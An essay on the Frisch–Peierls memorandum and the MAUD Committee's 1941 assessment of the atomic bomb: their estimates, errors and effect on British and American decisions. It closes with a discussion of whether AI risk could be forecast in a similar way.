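# The MAUD Committee and the Frisch–Peierls memorandum as a model for assessing AI risk

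## The Frisch–Peierls memorandum: what it calculated and what it advised

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a secret paper arguing that an atomic bomb was practical and might need only about a pound of a rare form of uranium. The British government asked a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check their claims, and the committee's 1941 reports helped start the British bomb programme and the American Manhattan Project. People who study the risks of advanced AI look to this episode because the scientists assessed a dangerous technology before anyone had built it, and governments acted on their findings.

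### Why a bomb looked impractical

Neutrons are uncharged particles in the nucleus, or core, of an atom. When one strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two, which is called fission. Frisch and his aunt, the physicist Lise Meitner, had worked this out over Christmas 1938. According to *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026), a single fission releases nearly a hundred million times the energy that one molecule gives off when paper burns. It also releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If each fission causes more than one other on average, the number of fissions grows exponentially in a chain reaction.

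Whether that happens depends first on size. Neutrons escape through the surface, and in a small lump most of them escape before they hit a nucleus. The critical mass is the amount of material at which fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those that escape. It depends on the cross-section, a measure of how likely a neutron is to cause a given reaction when it meets a nucleus. Physicists express the cross-section as an area, as if the nucleus were a target, and measure it in barns. The actual area of a uranium nucleus, seen face-on, is about 1.7 barns.

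The second complication is that natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. According to the history pages of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the Danish physicist Niels Bohr suggested in February 1939 that only uranium-235 accounted for fission by slow neutrons. Uranium-238 splits only when hit by fast neutrons, and it tends to absorb neutrons that have lost some of their speed, so the chain reaction stops in a block of ordinary uranium. Mixing the uranium with something like water slows the neutrons further and might sustain the reaction, but it would not make a bomb. A slow reaction heats the uranium, which expands and lets the neutrons escape, so the reaction stops after releasing about as much energy as ordinary high explosive.

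The one published figure was also discouraging. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin put the critical mass at about 40 tonnes, which was too heavy to drop from an aeroplane. His figure was for uranium oxide with the natural mix of isotopes, as the physicist and historian Cameron Reed notes in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, though people sometimes quote it without naming the material. Reed calls it a fast-neutron estimate there, but in *A reader Inquires*, Reed (2004) has Perrin considering slowed neutrons. Both papers specify the oxide.

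Bohr objected for a different reason. He accepted that uranium-235 was the active ingredient but thought nobody could get enough of it. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so separating them means exploiting a tiny difference in weight. Edward Teller, later a leading figure in the American hydrogen bomb work, heard Bohr make the case in 1939. In *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, a recollection recorded in 1996, Teller quotes him as saying that it could not be done "unless you wanted to turn the whole country into a factory". Other versions of the remark are worded slightly differently, but none includes a figure for how much uranium-235 a bomb would need.

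### The question about pure uranium-235

Peierls already had most of what he needed to calculate that figure. In 1939 he had improved on Perrin's mathematics and derived a formula for the critical size, but he put no numbers into it. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1979 that he had hesitated to publish it because the topic was dangerous (*Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Frisch reassured him. A new paper by Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler implied that a fast chain reaction would not work in practice, so the formula looked harmless, and Peierls published it in autumn 1939.

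Early in 1940, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone gave you a quantity of pure uranium-235. Peierls remembered the idea as a sort of science fiction, since laboratories had separated isotopes only in micrograms or milligrams. But without uranium-238 to absorb the neutrons, there is no need to slow them down, and a reaction that runs on fast neutrons can release a large share of its energy before the material flies apart. Frisch later wrote, in a passage that Reed reproduces in a collection of quotations, that the two men "stared at each other" at this point.

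Peierls thought others had not asked what pure uranium-235 would do because it seemed unobtainable, and had not worked out the cost of obtaining it in bulk because they did not know how little would be enough or how powerful it would be. He doubted that the German physicists had ever put the question in that form, though they knew enough physics to answer it.

### The estimate and its error

The calculation takes up a few lines in the technical half of *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* and uses four inputs. Frisch and Peierls took 2.3 neutrons per fission, from two independent measurements, and a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre for the metal. They assumed that neutrons do not bounce off nuclei to any important extent. They also assumed a fission cross-section of 10 barns, for which they had no direct measurement, only what they called "rather simple theoretical arguments" that almost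 every collision would cause fission. Peierls's formula then gave a sphere about the size of a golf ball, with a mass of 600 grams.

The modern value is about 46 kilograms, nearly eighty times as much. Most of the blame lies with the cross-section. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives today's best figure as 1.2 barns, so the guess was about eight times too high. (A note added to a reprint of the memorandum in March 1994 calls it "a surprising slip" and makes it only three times too high, which doesn't fit the modern data.)

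Any error in the cross-section is cubed in the estimate of the critical mass. If the true cross-section is half the assumed value, a neutron travels twice as far, on average, before it hits a nucleus, so the sphere has to be twice as wide to catch it and holds eight times as much metal. A cross-section eight times too high should therefore have made the estimated mass more than five hundred times too small. The actual discrepancy is much smaller because other simplifications made the estimate larger. Frisch and Peierls ignored the bouncing of neutrons, which keeps them inside the metal for longer, and assumed that uranium was less dense than it is. Peierls was being generous in 1979 when he called the cross-section "somewhat" overrated and said he thought the final estimate had not been far off.

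Peierls blamed the 10-barn figure on too literal a reading of Bohr and Wheeler. Chadwick suspects it came from a Paris measurement of 10 to 11 barns, which was for natural uranium and counted all collisions, whether or not they caused fission. Using that measurement is less strange than it sounds if you believe that nearly every collision with uranium-235 causes fission, and J. M. Pearson argues in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) that the choice was not unreasonable at the time. But Chadwick points out that better evidence was in print. The Bohr and Wheeler paper that Frisch and Peierls were using included a measurement by the American physicist Merle Tuve of fission in natural uranium with fast neutrons, which implied a cross-section for uranium-235 of about 0.4 barns. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and later a member of the MAUD Committee,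 noticed the conflict and set about measuring the cross-section properly.

The memorandum's estimate of the critical mass, 600 grams, was too low by a factor of nearly eighty, but its practical conclusion was still right. That conclusion depended only on whether a bomb would need tonnes of material or an amount that an aircraft could carry. The correct figure, 46 kilograms, is about 100 pounds. A typical bomb of the Second World War weighed 500 pounds, according to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

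There was some luck in this, though. With Tuve's 0.4 barns and the other inputs unchanged, the same formula gives roughly nine tonnes, more than any bomber of 1940 could carry. The two relevant published measurements thus led to opposite conclusions, and the one that Frisch and Peierls seem to have relied on was proportionally further from the truth than the one they missed. The coarseness of the question protected them only because the real critical mass was also small enough for a bomber to carry. Reed also records a related remark by Emilio Segrè, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, that all the committees and plans would have come to nothing if a few cross-sections had differed by a factor of two.

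The error also affected cost and time, because eighty times as much uranium-235 requires eighty times as much separation. Frisch and Peierls admitted that they knew too little about large chemical plants to give a reliable price, but they called the cost "certainly not prohibitive" and thought that, in the best case, separating enough for a bomb would take several months. Peierls recalled them telling each other that the project would be worth doing even if the plant cost as much as a battleship. The Americans ended up spending about two billion dollars, and the uranium bomb was not ready until the summer of 1945, so Bohr had been closer about the size of the effort.

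Frisch and Peierls did well to say where their answer might be wrong. They wrote that the only uncertainty concerned the critical size, that their figure for it rested on unconfirmed theoretical ideas, and that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build. "Only" was too strong, given what they had just admitted about cost. But a laboratory could measure the critical size, whereas AI forecasters usually can't point to a quantity they could measure. They also proposed a test, writing that the point could be "definitely settled" once a small amount of uranium-235 had been separated.

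### What they advised

The other half of the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, about three pages long, contains no mathematics. It describes what the bomb would do to people and what the government should do about it. Frisch and Peierls (1940) expected an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to destroy life over an area that would probably cover the centre of a big city. This estimate was far too low, as Nagamiya puts the Hiroshima bomb at about 15,000 tons of TNT. They also expected radiation to kill anyone who entered the area for days afterwards, and the wind to carry radioactive material that might kill people several miles away.

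Frisch and Peierls saw no effective defence. No structure could be expected to withstand the blast, and no shelter would work on a large scale. The only protective measure they could suggest was to train squads to map the contaminated ground with instruments, from lead-plated cars or aircraft, and keep people out of it. Even this required new research, because the safe dose of radiation was not known accurately enough.

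Frisch and Peierls said they did not feel competent to discuss the strategic value of such a weapon, but they still commented on it. They wrote that any use of the bomb would probably kill many civilians because the wind would spread the radioactivity, and that this "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They also considered its use against a naval base, but thought that flooding and radioactivity would probably kill many civilians there too.

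Frisch and Peierls advised Britain to begin production without delay, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the bomb, because Germany might build one. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the idea. But all the theoretical data were in print, a separation plant need not be large enough to attract notice, and Klaus Clusius, who invented what they considered the best separation method, was a professor in Munich. They argued that the most effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one, and that it would be too late to start once Britain learned that Germany had the bomb. Reed reads this as anticipating the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

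The argument holds as long as a German bomb was possible, even if unlikely, and being late would have been far worse than building a bomb for nothing. That makes it hard to refute, but it would also have supported the same course whatever the Germans were doing. Frisch and Peierls did tell the government to find out, by looking for German purchases of uranium, activity at the mines in Czechoslovakia, and news of where Clusius was and what he was working on. They also wanted the paper kept secret, because a rumour linking isotope separation to a bomb might be all a German scientist needed. Germany turned out to have no bomb. Werner Heisenberg, who led much of the German work, said after the war that his colleagues had seen the possibility and judged the effort too great for wartime. Sherwin doubted this account when he raised it with Peierls, who was more inclined to accept it.

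Frisch and Peierls thought the bomb might be unfit for Britain to use, yet they urged Britain to start making it at once. They reconciled these positions by proposing the bomb as a counter-threat, but did not address who would control it once it existed or what would ensure that it remained only a threat. Still, the memorandum included the moral objection alongside the physics before anyone had isolated a gram of uranium-235. Reed considers the memorandum the first technical description of nuclear weapons, with their military and ethical implications, to reach high officials in either Britain or America. It went well beyond the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein had signed for President Roosevelt the previous August.

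Frisch and Peierls took the memorandum to Marcus Oliphant, the head of their department, who forwarded it to Sir Henry Tizard, chairman of the government's Committee on the Scientific Survey of Air Warfare. Tizard turned to George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London. According to Peierls, the physicists studying uranium for the government had just concluded that nothing could come of it in wartime and were about to end their work. The memorandum changed their minds. Because Frisch and Peierls were officially enemy aliens, the authorities had kept them out of radar research, which was considered more sensitive, leaving them free to think about uranium. Once the memorandum became top secret, the same status prevented them from seeing it again, according to the University of Birmingham.

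## How the MAUD Committee tested the claim and how its report led to action

Tizard asked George Thomson to look into the memorandum. Thomson had given up on uranium by February 1940, after his team failed to start a chain reaction, and in 1939 Tizard had put the odds against an atomic bomb at 100,000 to one. The MAUD Committee (1941) later wrote that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief", which was true of Thomson, its chairman.

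The committee first met on 10 April 1940, at the Royal Society in London. Thomson's original colleagues were the physicists James Chadwick, John Cockcroft, Marcus Oliphant and Philip Moon. Patrick Blackett, Charles Ellis and the chemist Norman Haworth joined later. (MAUD looks like an acronym, but the name came from a telegram in which Niels Bohr mentioned Maud Ray, a housekeeper from Kent. Its British readers took the words for a code.)

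### The work at four universities

The committee had no laboratory, so it split the work among four universities. Chadwick's group at Liverpool measured cross-sections, and Franz Simon's at Oxford studied isotope separation. Cambridge studied slow reactions that might produce power. At Birmingham, Peierls's group worked on the theory of the bomb while Haworth's chemists handled uranium compounds. The universities paid for all the work until September 1940. The Ministry of Aircraft Production then gave them contracts worth only about £12,000 in all, and ordered £5,000 worth of uranium hexafluoride, the one known gas containing uranium.

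Frisch and Peierls were not on the committee at first because they were enemy aliens. In September 1940 the committee put both men on a new technical subcommittee. This gave it the best people available but made its check of their claim less independent than it looks. Frisch moved to Liverpool, where Chadwick's group was measuring the cross-section he had guessed, and Peierls's group interpreted the results from all the other laboratories. Chadwick's doubts about their figure helped keep the check independent, as did the decisive measurement, which came from America.

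American papers from the spring of 1940 pointed to a cross-section much smaller than the memorandum's 10 barns. The Liverpool group had no pure uranium-235, so it used natural uranium and got inconclusive results that, if anything, favoured Frisch and Peierls. By March 1941 the American physicist Alfred Nier had separated a microscopic amount of uranium-235. It was too scarce to send to England, so Chadwick sent a list of the measurements he wanted to Merle Tuve's group in Washington. The cross-section turned out to be well below 10 barns, which raised the estimated critical mass from 600 grams to about 8 kilograms. The new estimate was still far too low, but it meant that a bomb remained practical. Chadwick later recalled that he started taking sleeping pills that spring, when he realised a bomb was inevitable.

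The committee also replaced the memorandum's method of separation. Clusius's method, which used a hot wire inside a tall tube, was slow and needed a great deal of energy. Simon's group preferred gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium hexafluoride through a barrier full of tiny holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly faster, but a single pass hardly changes the mixture, so the gas has to go through many times. In December 1940 Simon described a plant with 18,000 separation units that would cover 40 acres, employ 1,200 people and produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. He thought it would cost about £4 million. But hexafluoride was scarce and corrosive, so his group had tested its copper gauze barrier with carbon dioxide and water vapour instead.

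The remaining question was how much damage the explosion would do. Maurice Pryce, at Liverpool, calculated that between 1 and 10 per cent of the uranium would split before the bomb blew itself apart. George Kistiakowsky, an American chemist, objected that most of the energy would merely heat the surrounding air and do little damage. Peierls and others, including the Cambridge physicist Geoffrey Taylor, worked out how the blast would spread and concluded that Kistiakowsky was wrong.

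### The reports of July 1941

The MAUD Committee concluded that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. It compared this to the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. It estimated that a plant producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million, and thought Britain could have enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943. A gun would set off the explosion by firing two pieces of uranium together, and an expert at Woolwich thought the method could be worked out in one or two months. The committee called the scheme practicable and "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". It recommended giving the work the highest priority and closer collaboration with the Americans.

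The committee was fairly open about what it did not know. It wrote that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because a lump below the critical mass does nothing. It admitted that the critical size was still uncertain but thought the error was most unlikely to be large enough to matter. However, it gave no range for the size or the cost. It sensibly recommended delaying any really large spending until a 20-stage model of the plant had passed its tests.

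The committee's general statement omitted the memorandum's moral objection. The committee listed the radioactivity as a further effect of the weapon and counted its "large moral effect", meaning the shock to morale, as an advantage. The argument also depended less on the German threat. The committee warned that its ideas would occur to "any capable physicist", but added that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, since no nation would want to be without such a weapon.

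The committee dealt with power separately, in the four-page *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the use of Uranium* (1941). The Cambridge group had good evidence that uranium oxide mixed with heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) would sustain a slow reaction. The committee thought such a reactor was promising for peacetime but of little use in the current war. It wanted research to continue on plutonium, a new element that a reactor could make from uranium-238 and that might also work in a bomb.

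Blackett dissented from the report on the bomb. He accepted the physics but did not believe Britain could produce a bomb by 1943 or at anything close to the estimated cost, and he wanted to take the project to the Americans. He was right on each point. He also had more experience than any other member of advising the armed forces on what they could do.

### The decision in London

Lord Cherwell, the physicist who advised Winston Churchill on science, had followed the committee's work closely. In late August 1941 he wrote to Churchill that the scientists put the odds at ten to one in favour of success within two years. He himself put them between even money and two to one against. He still urged Churchill to go ahead, saying it would be unforgivable to let Germany get there first. Churchill replied that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but would not stand in the way of improvement,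 and the chiefs of staff agreed within days.

Meanwhile, a panel of scientists under Lord Hankey, a senior minister, was conducting the formal review. It reported in late September, after Churchill had given his approval. The panel thought the two-year estimate was too optimistic and wanted the full-scale plant built in Canada. That autumn the government set up a directorate with the deliberately dull name of Tube Alloys. Sir John Anderson was the minister responsible, and Wallace Akers of the chemical company ICI ran it. Peierls, whom the authorities had kept off the MAUD Committee, sat on the directorate's technical committee from the start.

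Although Frisch and Peierls had been kept off the committee, the review still gave the Soviet Union access to the British findings. Hankey's private secretary, John Cairncross, was a Soviet spy, and in September 1941 he sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Soviets therefore had the findings at about the same time as the American scientists, and perhaps slightly earlier. He counts the mere fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important secrets. The Soviets did little with the findings at first, since Germany had invaded that summer, but in March 1942 Stalin received a report that drew on the British papers.

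### The decision in Washington

The American government had set up a uranium committee in October 1939 under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist. The British sent him their minutes and reports and heard almost nothing back. Oliphant flew to the United States in late August 1941 and found that Briggs had locked the papers in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Oliphant then met the committee and told it to work only on the bomb, which he said would cost $25 million, more than Britain could afford. He also persuaded Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Berkeley, who began to argue for the bomb project in Washington.

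Briggs was not the only American official to receive the committee's findings, although the usual account is that he nearly buried the report. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American programme, a liaison office in London had already sent a draft in July to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, and to his deputy, the chemist James Conant. Oliphant's main contribution was to get influential physicists to push for action, which probably made it easier for Bush to proceed.

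Bush took the British findings to President Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt told him to move quickly but, as *The Manhattan Project* describes it, to stay within research and development. Bush was to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, and he would need the president's further approval to move to production.

Bush also mentioned that in Britain the scientists advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want that in America. He reserved policy for a small group of senior officials, and Bush then told the atomic scientists not to discuss or even consider it. The group included Bush and Conant, so the rule excluded the people doing the research but not everyone with scientific training. Ord considers the rule a large mistake, because much of the best early thinking about atomic policy came from the scientists, while the politicians spent little time on it.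 He suggests that the government could have commissioned the scientists' advice without promising to follow it. That seems right, though scientists with access to ministers don't always raise the awkward questions, as the MAUD report shows.

Bush had meanwhile asked for an American check on the British claims. Arthur Compton, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the University of Chicago, had been reviewing the uranium work for the National Academy of Sciences since the spring, and Bush had added engineers to Compton's committee. When Compton asked the engineers in October how long a bomb would take and what it would cost, they refused to answer because they didn't have enough data. Compton felt the government needed an estimate. By his later account, he suggested three to five years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected.

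The report that the National Academy of Sciences (1941) committee signed on 6 November gives lower figures than he remembered: $50 million to $100 million for the separation plant and about $30 million for everything else, with bombs available in three or four years. The signatories, who included Kistiakowsky, called the costs "only the roughest estimates". They put the mass of uranium-235 at between 2 and 100 kilograms, and added that the exact size within those limits was not of major importance. They also expected a much weaker blast than the British did.

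Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November, and the president replied on 19 January 1942, after the United States had entered the war. Bush had already set up a group to plan the engineering, as the Nuclear Museum notes. In both Washington and London, the leader gave his first approval before the independent review was complete. The American review was not wholly independent either, since it used Pryce's secret paper to estimate how much of the uranium would split. But Enrico Fermi and Compton had made their own calculations and got similar results.

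Some of this might have happened without MAUD, because the Americans were already working on uranium. In May 1941, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* gave better than even odds that work already under way would produce a slow chain reaction in natural uranium. Chemists at Berkeley had isolated plutonium the previous winter, and Lawrence was complaining about the pace before Oliphant arrived. But the American work was aimed mainly at power. Ord finds that the American programme went two years without considering a fast-neutron uranium-235 bomb, until the British explained it. Compton's first two reviews had disappointed Bush, and only the third, after MAUD, took the uranium-235 bomb as its main subject.

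Even without MAUD, the attack on Pearl Harbor would presumably have brought more money for uranium research, and someone in America would have realized before long that a fast-neutron bomb was possible. MAUD therefore probably saved months rather than years. But the first uranium bomb was ready only weeks before Japan surrendered, so a few months may have determined whether it was used in the war.

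### Forecast and outcome

The table compares the two 1941 forecasts with the uranium bomb that the Americans dropped on Hiroshima. The outcomes and the British energy figure are from Ord or calculated from his figures.

| | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 per bomb | about 11 kg | 2 to 100 kg | about 51 kg |
| Energy per kg, in tons of TNT | about 360 | about 300 | about 250 |
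| Cost of separation plant | $20 million | $50–100 million | at least $870 million |
| First bomb | material by end of 1943 | late 1944 to late 1945 | August 1945 |

Both groups estimated the energy per kilogram well. Ord credits the MAUD report with predicting an explosion equivalent to 3,600 tons of TNT for 10 kilograms of uranium-235, twice the 1,800 tons in the committee's opening statement. The larger figure is the total energy released. Pryce calculated that each kilogram releases as much energy as 180 tons of TNT for every 1 per cent of it that splits, so 10 kilograms at 2 per cent gives 3,600 tons. The 1,800 tons is the destructive effect, and the committee presumably halved the energy to allow for what would be lost as heat. That was a good guess, since roughly half the energy of an atomic bomb exploding in air goes into blast. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13,000 tons, nearly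 four times the 3,600 tons forecast, mainly because it contained much more uranium.

The cost estimate was far worse. Ord writes that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times the British forecast, but he describes the forecast plant as producing 10 bombs a year. The report's figure is three a month, which fits its forecast output of a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, enough for about 32 bombs a year at 25 pounds each. The cost comparison still holds if one measures output in kilograms. At the end of the war the American plants were producing enough for one bomb every two months, or a little under a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, so the Americans paid over 40 times the forecast price for slightly less than the forecast output. Measured in bombs, output was about a sixth of the committee's forecast.

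Some of the money went on building several kinds of plant at once, in case one failed. But the gaseous diffusion plant alone, the kind Simon had designed, cost roughly 20 times the forecast to build. Ord also finds that the forecast operating cost per bomb was about 70 times too low. It was $1.4 million, and the actual figure was $97 million. The actual figure spreads all operating costs to the end of 1945 over three bombs, so it includes start-up costs. Each bomb also needed five or six times as much uranium as expected, so the forecast operating cost per kilogram was about thirteen times too low.

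As one would expect, the physicists were good at the physics and very bad at estimating the cost of an industry that did not yet exist. The engineers on Compton's committee declined to give a cost figure, rightly saying that nobody had the data, and when the committee did supply one, it was too low by a factor of nine or more. The forecast of three or four years was correct, although meeting it took far more money than expected.

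If the true cost had been known, it would probably have ruled out a British plant. At the wartime exchange rate, $870 million was about £220 million, and when British officials later considered building a bomb without American help, they concluded that it would cost too much and come too late. The true cost need not have stopped the research, which was all that Churchill's approval paid for at first.

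The United States could afford the whole programme, which Ord calculates cost about as much as nine days of the country's war spending, plutonium included. By the end of 1942 the estimate for a diffusion plant producing a kilogram a day had risen to $150 million, more than seven times the MAUD figure, and the project kept growing. But in October 1941 the country was still at peace. If Bush had told Roosevelt then that the bomb would cost two billion dollars, the president might well have asked only for more research. The low estimate made it easy to start, and by the time the real costs emerged the country was at war and the project was already under way.

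A correct estimate would also have weakened the argument about Germany. If a bomb cost £5 million, Germany could easily have been building one, and Cherwell was right to worry. At 40 times that price, in wartime, a German bomb was much less likely, and Heisenberg's colleagues did judge the effort too great. By underestimating the cost, the committee strengthened the case for going ahead, because the bomb looked easier for Britain to build and the German threat looked more urgent.

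## Whether AI risk can be estimated as the bomb was

Writers on AI often draw on nuclear history, but seldom on this part of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern what came after the bomb, such as arms races, treaties, international inspections and power station safety. Hatz identifies three that examine the years between the discovery of fission and the first atomic test: a study of the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret, a study of the failed American plan of 1946 for international control, and Ord's report. The review mentions neither the MAUD Committee nor the Frisch–Peierls memorandum.

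Ord's report is the fullest treatment of MAUD by anyone writing with AI in mind. Ord doesn't expect history to repeat, since the world is not on the brink of total war and AI is not a weapon. He treats the story of the bomb as an account of a different but related situation. He checks MAUD's estimates against the outcome but does not propose making such an estimate for AI. Anyone arguing for one has to piece the case together from writers who were concerned with other parts of the story.

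### The case for trying

In *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history, observes that the bomb was hard to build but comparatively easy to predict. The American government approved the project mainly on the basis of pen-and-paper calculations, before anyone had demonstrated a chain reaction and when uranium-235 had been isolated only in minuscule amounts. Physicists had also roughly predicted how readily plutonium would split before anyone had made any. So a technology isn't impossible to estimate just because it doesn't exist yet.

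The estimates could also be very rough and still be useful. The American review of November 1941 gave a fifty-fold range for the uranium-235 in a bomb, which was good enough to act on. Some decisions about AI might need no more precision than that. Suppose a government would ban any system with more than a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. An estimate of between 1 and 50 per cent would be enough to justify a ban, because even the low end is above the limit. But the government couldn't decide from an estimate of between one in a million and 10 per cent, because its limit lies inside that range.

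### How close is AGI?

Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), asked how anyone could tell when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, was only a Manhattan Project away. The MAUD Committee had faced much the same question about the bomb in 1941, though Levin and Maas don't mention it. They use "runway" for the stage when the theory is clear enough for massive funding to finish the job quickly. Before that stage, money doesn't help much. They suggest that if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on.

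On the runway, the problem's "surface area" changes. Surface area is how easily people can divide the problem into parts and work on them at the same time. By July 1941 the bomb had plenty of it. One group could design a separation plant while another measured cross-sections and a third worked on the gun. Levin and Maas suggest looking for the same thing in AI. They also suggest looking at how performance grows with computing power and data, how much of the remaining progress money can buy, whether there are several approaches to try in parallel, and how fast experiments give results. Their last signal is the behaviour of laboratories, investors and governments, who may know things that outsiders don't.

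In 2020 Levin and Maas judged it most likely that AI was approaching the runway but had not reached it, and they relied mostly on that last signal. Almost none of the leading laboratories claimed to have a full plan for AGI. No laboratory had secured billions of dollars in annual funding, although five technology companies each had research budgets of more than $10 billion a year. There were no credible rumours of a secret government project. Levin and Maas allowed that the field might already be on the runway if enlarging models like GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of that year, turned out to be enough. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million, which they noted was less than the price of one fighter jet's missiles and its pilot's helmet.

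Levin and Maas put the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak spending at $80 billion a year, a scale they thought effectively beyond the private sector. But by spring 2026, a single company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a reported annualised revenue of $45 billion, more than half that amount. A note published with Rosenfeld's *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026) gives this figure and says it was up from $9 billion the previous December.

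This doesn't prove that AI has reached the runway. Large sums of money are weaker evidence that AGI is near than they would have been in 2020. A laboratory with little to sell could then have attracted tens of billions only by persuading people that AGI was near, whereas customers who now pay a company $45 billion a year may simply like its products. Investors and governments can also be wrong. Levin and Maas give the example of the American defence agency DARPA, which spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on what people would now call AGI, in the mistaken belief that the science was ready. Hatz notes that an American government commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024, but that was only a recommendation.

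The 2020 verdict is out of date. It also relied on investors' behavior as indirect evidence of the state of AI, which the MAUD Committee did not have to do for nuclear physics.

Misjudging the runway could also do harm. Levin and Maas expect a government that thinks it can sprint to AGI to assume that its rivals can too, and to start at once. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee from the research organisation RAND, Mitre (2025) likewise warns that nations' beliefs about AGI's feasibility could matter as much as the technology. In 1941, MAUD's low estimate of the cost similarly made a German bomb look more likely than it was.

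### The missing critical mass

The main objection to a MAUD-style estimate for AI is that the physicists had a theory and AI has no comparable one. With Peierls's formula, they could calculate the mass of uranium-235 that a bomb needed from a few measurable quantities. When Tuve's group corrected the cross-section, nobody had to change the theory or argue about what the new number meant.

No accepted theory connects an AI system's computing power or test scores to an amount of harm in this way. Barak thinks people can predict near-term progress on particular tests fairly reliably, but he considers it still "highly problematic" to predict much further ahead or to say what the scores will mean for the world. He criticizes people for filling the gap with polls of scientists and other dubious calculations, which he calls "cargo cult science", work that copies the form of science without the substance.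 A 2023 UK government paper acknowledged that there were no universally agreed ways to measure particularly dangerous characteristics of AI. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international agenda for AI safety research, still listed metrology, the science of measurement, among the things that AI risk assessment needed.

Payne, in *Can regulation stop artificial intelligence wiping out humanity?* (2023), argues that everyone knows what a nuclear explosion is, whereas there is no settled idea of what superintelligence would be. A regulator could try to measure what a system can do, but Payne doubts that this works if the regulator can't specify what it is looking for. Measuring computing power instead is not much better, because plenty of harmless work needs powerful computers, hardware keeps improving, and superintelligence might come from another technique that needs less computing power.

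Payne is right about superintelligence, but an assessment can start with a fairly definite capability. Mitre asks what the American government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent. Testers could check most of that claim. It would be harder to estimate how many hospitals or power grids somebody would manage to disable with the model.

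Measures of AI capability have become much better since Payne and Barak wrote. The research group Epoch AI now combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that people can compare models from different years and draw a trend line through the best scores.

A trend like this is useful for guessing how capable next year's models will be, but the scale has no equivalent of the critical mass. Before anyone had a piece of uranium-235 to test, the physicists could roughly estimate how much would explode. Nobody knows at what score an AI system becomes dangerous, or whether the danger depends on the score at all. Without a theory to explain the trend, it is also hard to know what to conclude when a model scores above it.

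Forecasts of AI's progress and dangers are uncertain. In 2020 Levin and Maas wrote that a large proportion of AI researchers expected AI to outperform people at many or all tasks within four or five decades. They could not say whether AGI would arrive with GPT-5 or GPT-12, even if enlarging existing models was enough to produce it. In 2025 Mitre wanted the American government to plan for a million-programmer model within a few years, but still called the pace of progress towards AGI "uncertain and hotly debated". The UK government paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but said many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely.

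Forecasts of the bomb were once just as scattered. In 1939 Tizard thought a bomb almost impossible, but by the end of 1941 the British and American reviews differed by only a year or two on when the first one would be ready. A calculation and a handful of measurements had narrowed the disagreement. AI forecasters also have new results, but they have no agreed way to work out how many years a given result should take off the forecast.

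### Whether it works and whether it does harm

Even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would be a feasibility assessment, a judgement of whether something can be built, at what cost and how soon. A risk assessment estimates what harm may occur, how likely it is and how severe it would be. For the bomb, the two assessments were nearly the same because the weapon was meant to cause harm. If it worked and somebody dropped it on a city, the damage would follow from the energy released, and the MAUD Committee could cite the explosion at Halifax to illustrate that damage.

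A more capable AI system is not always more dangerous. Barak points out that the same system can help a hacker find a flaw in a program and help the program's maker repair it first, and that nobody knows which side will gain more. In some cases, such as self-driving cars, a more capable system is safer. So someone who knew exactly how capable a model would be might still not know whether it would increase or reduce a particular danger.

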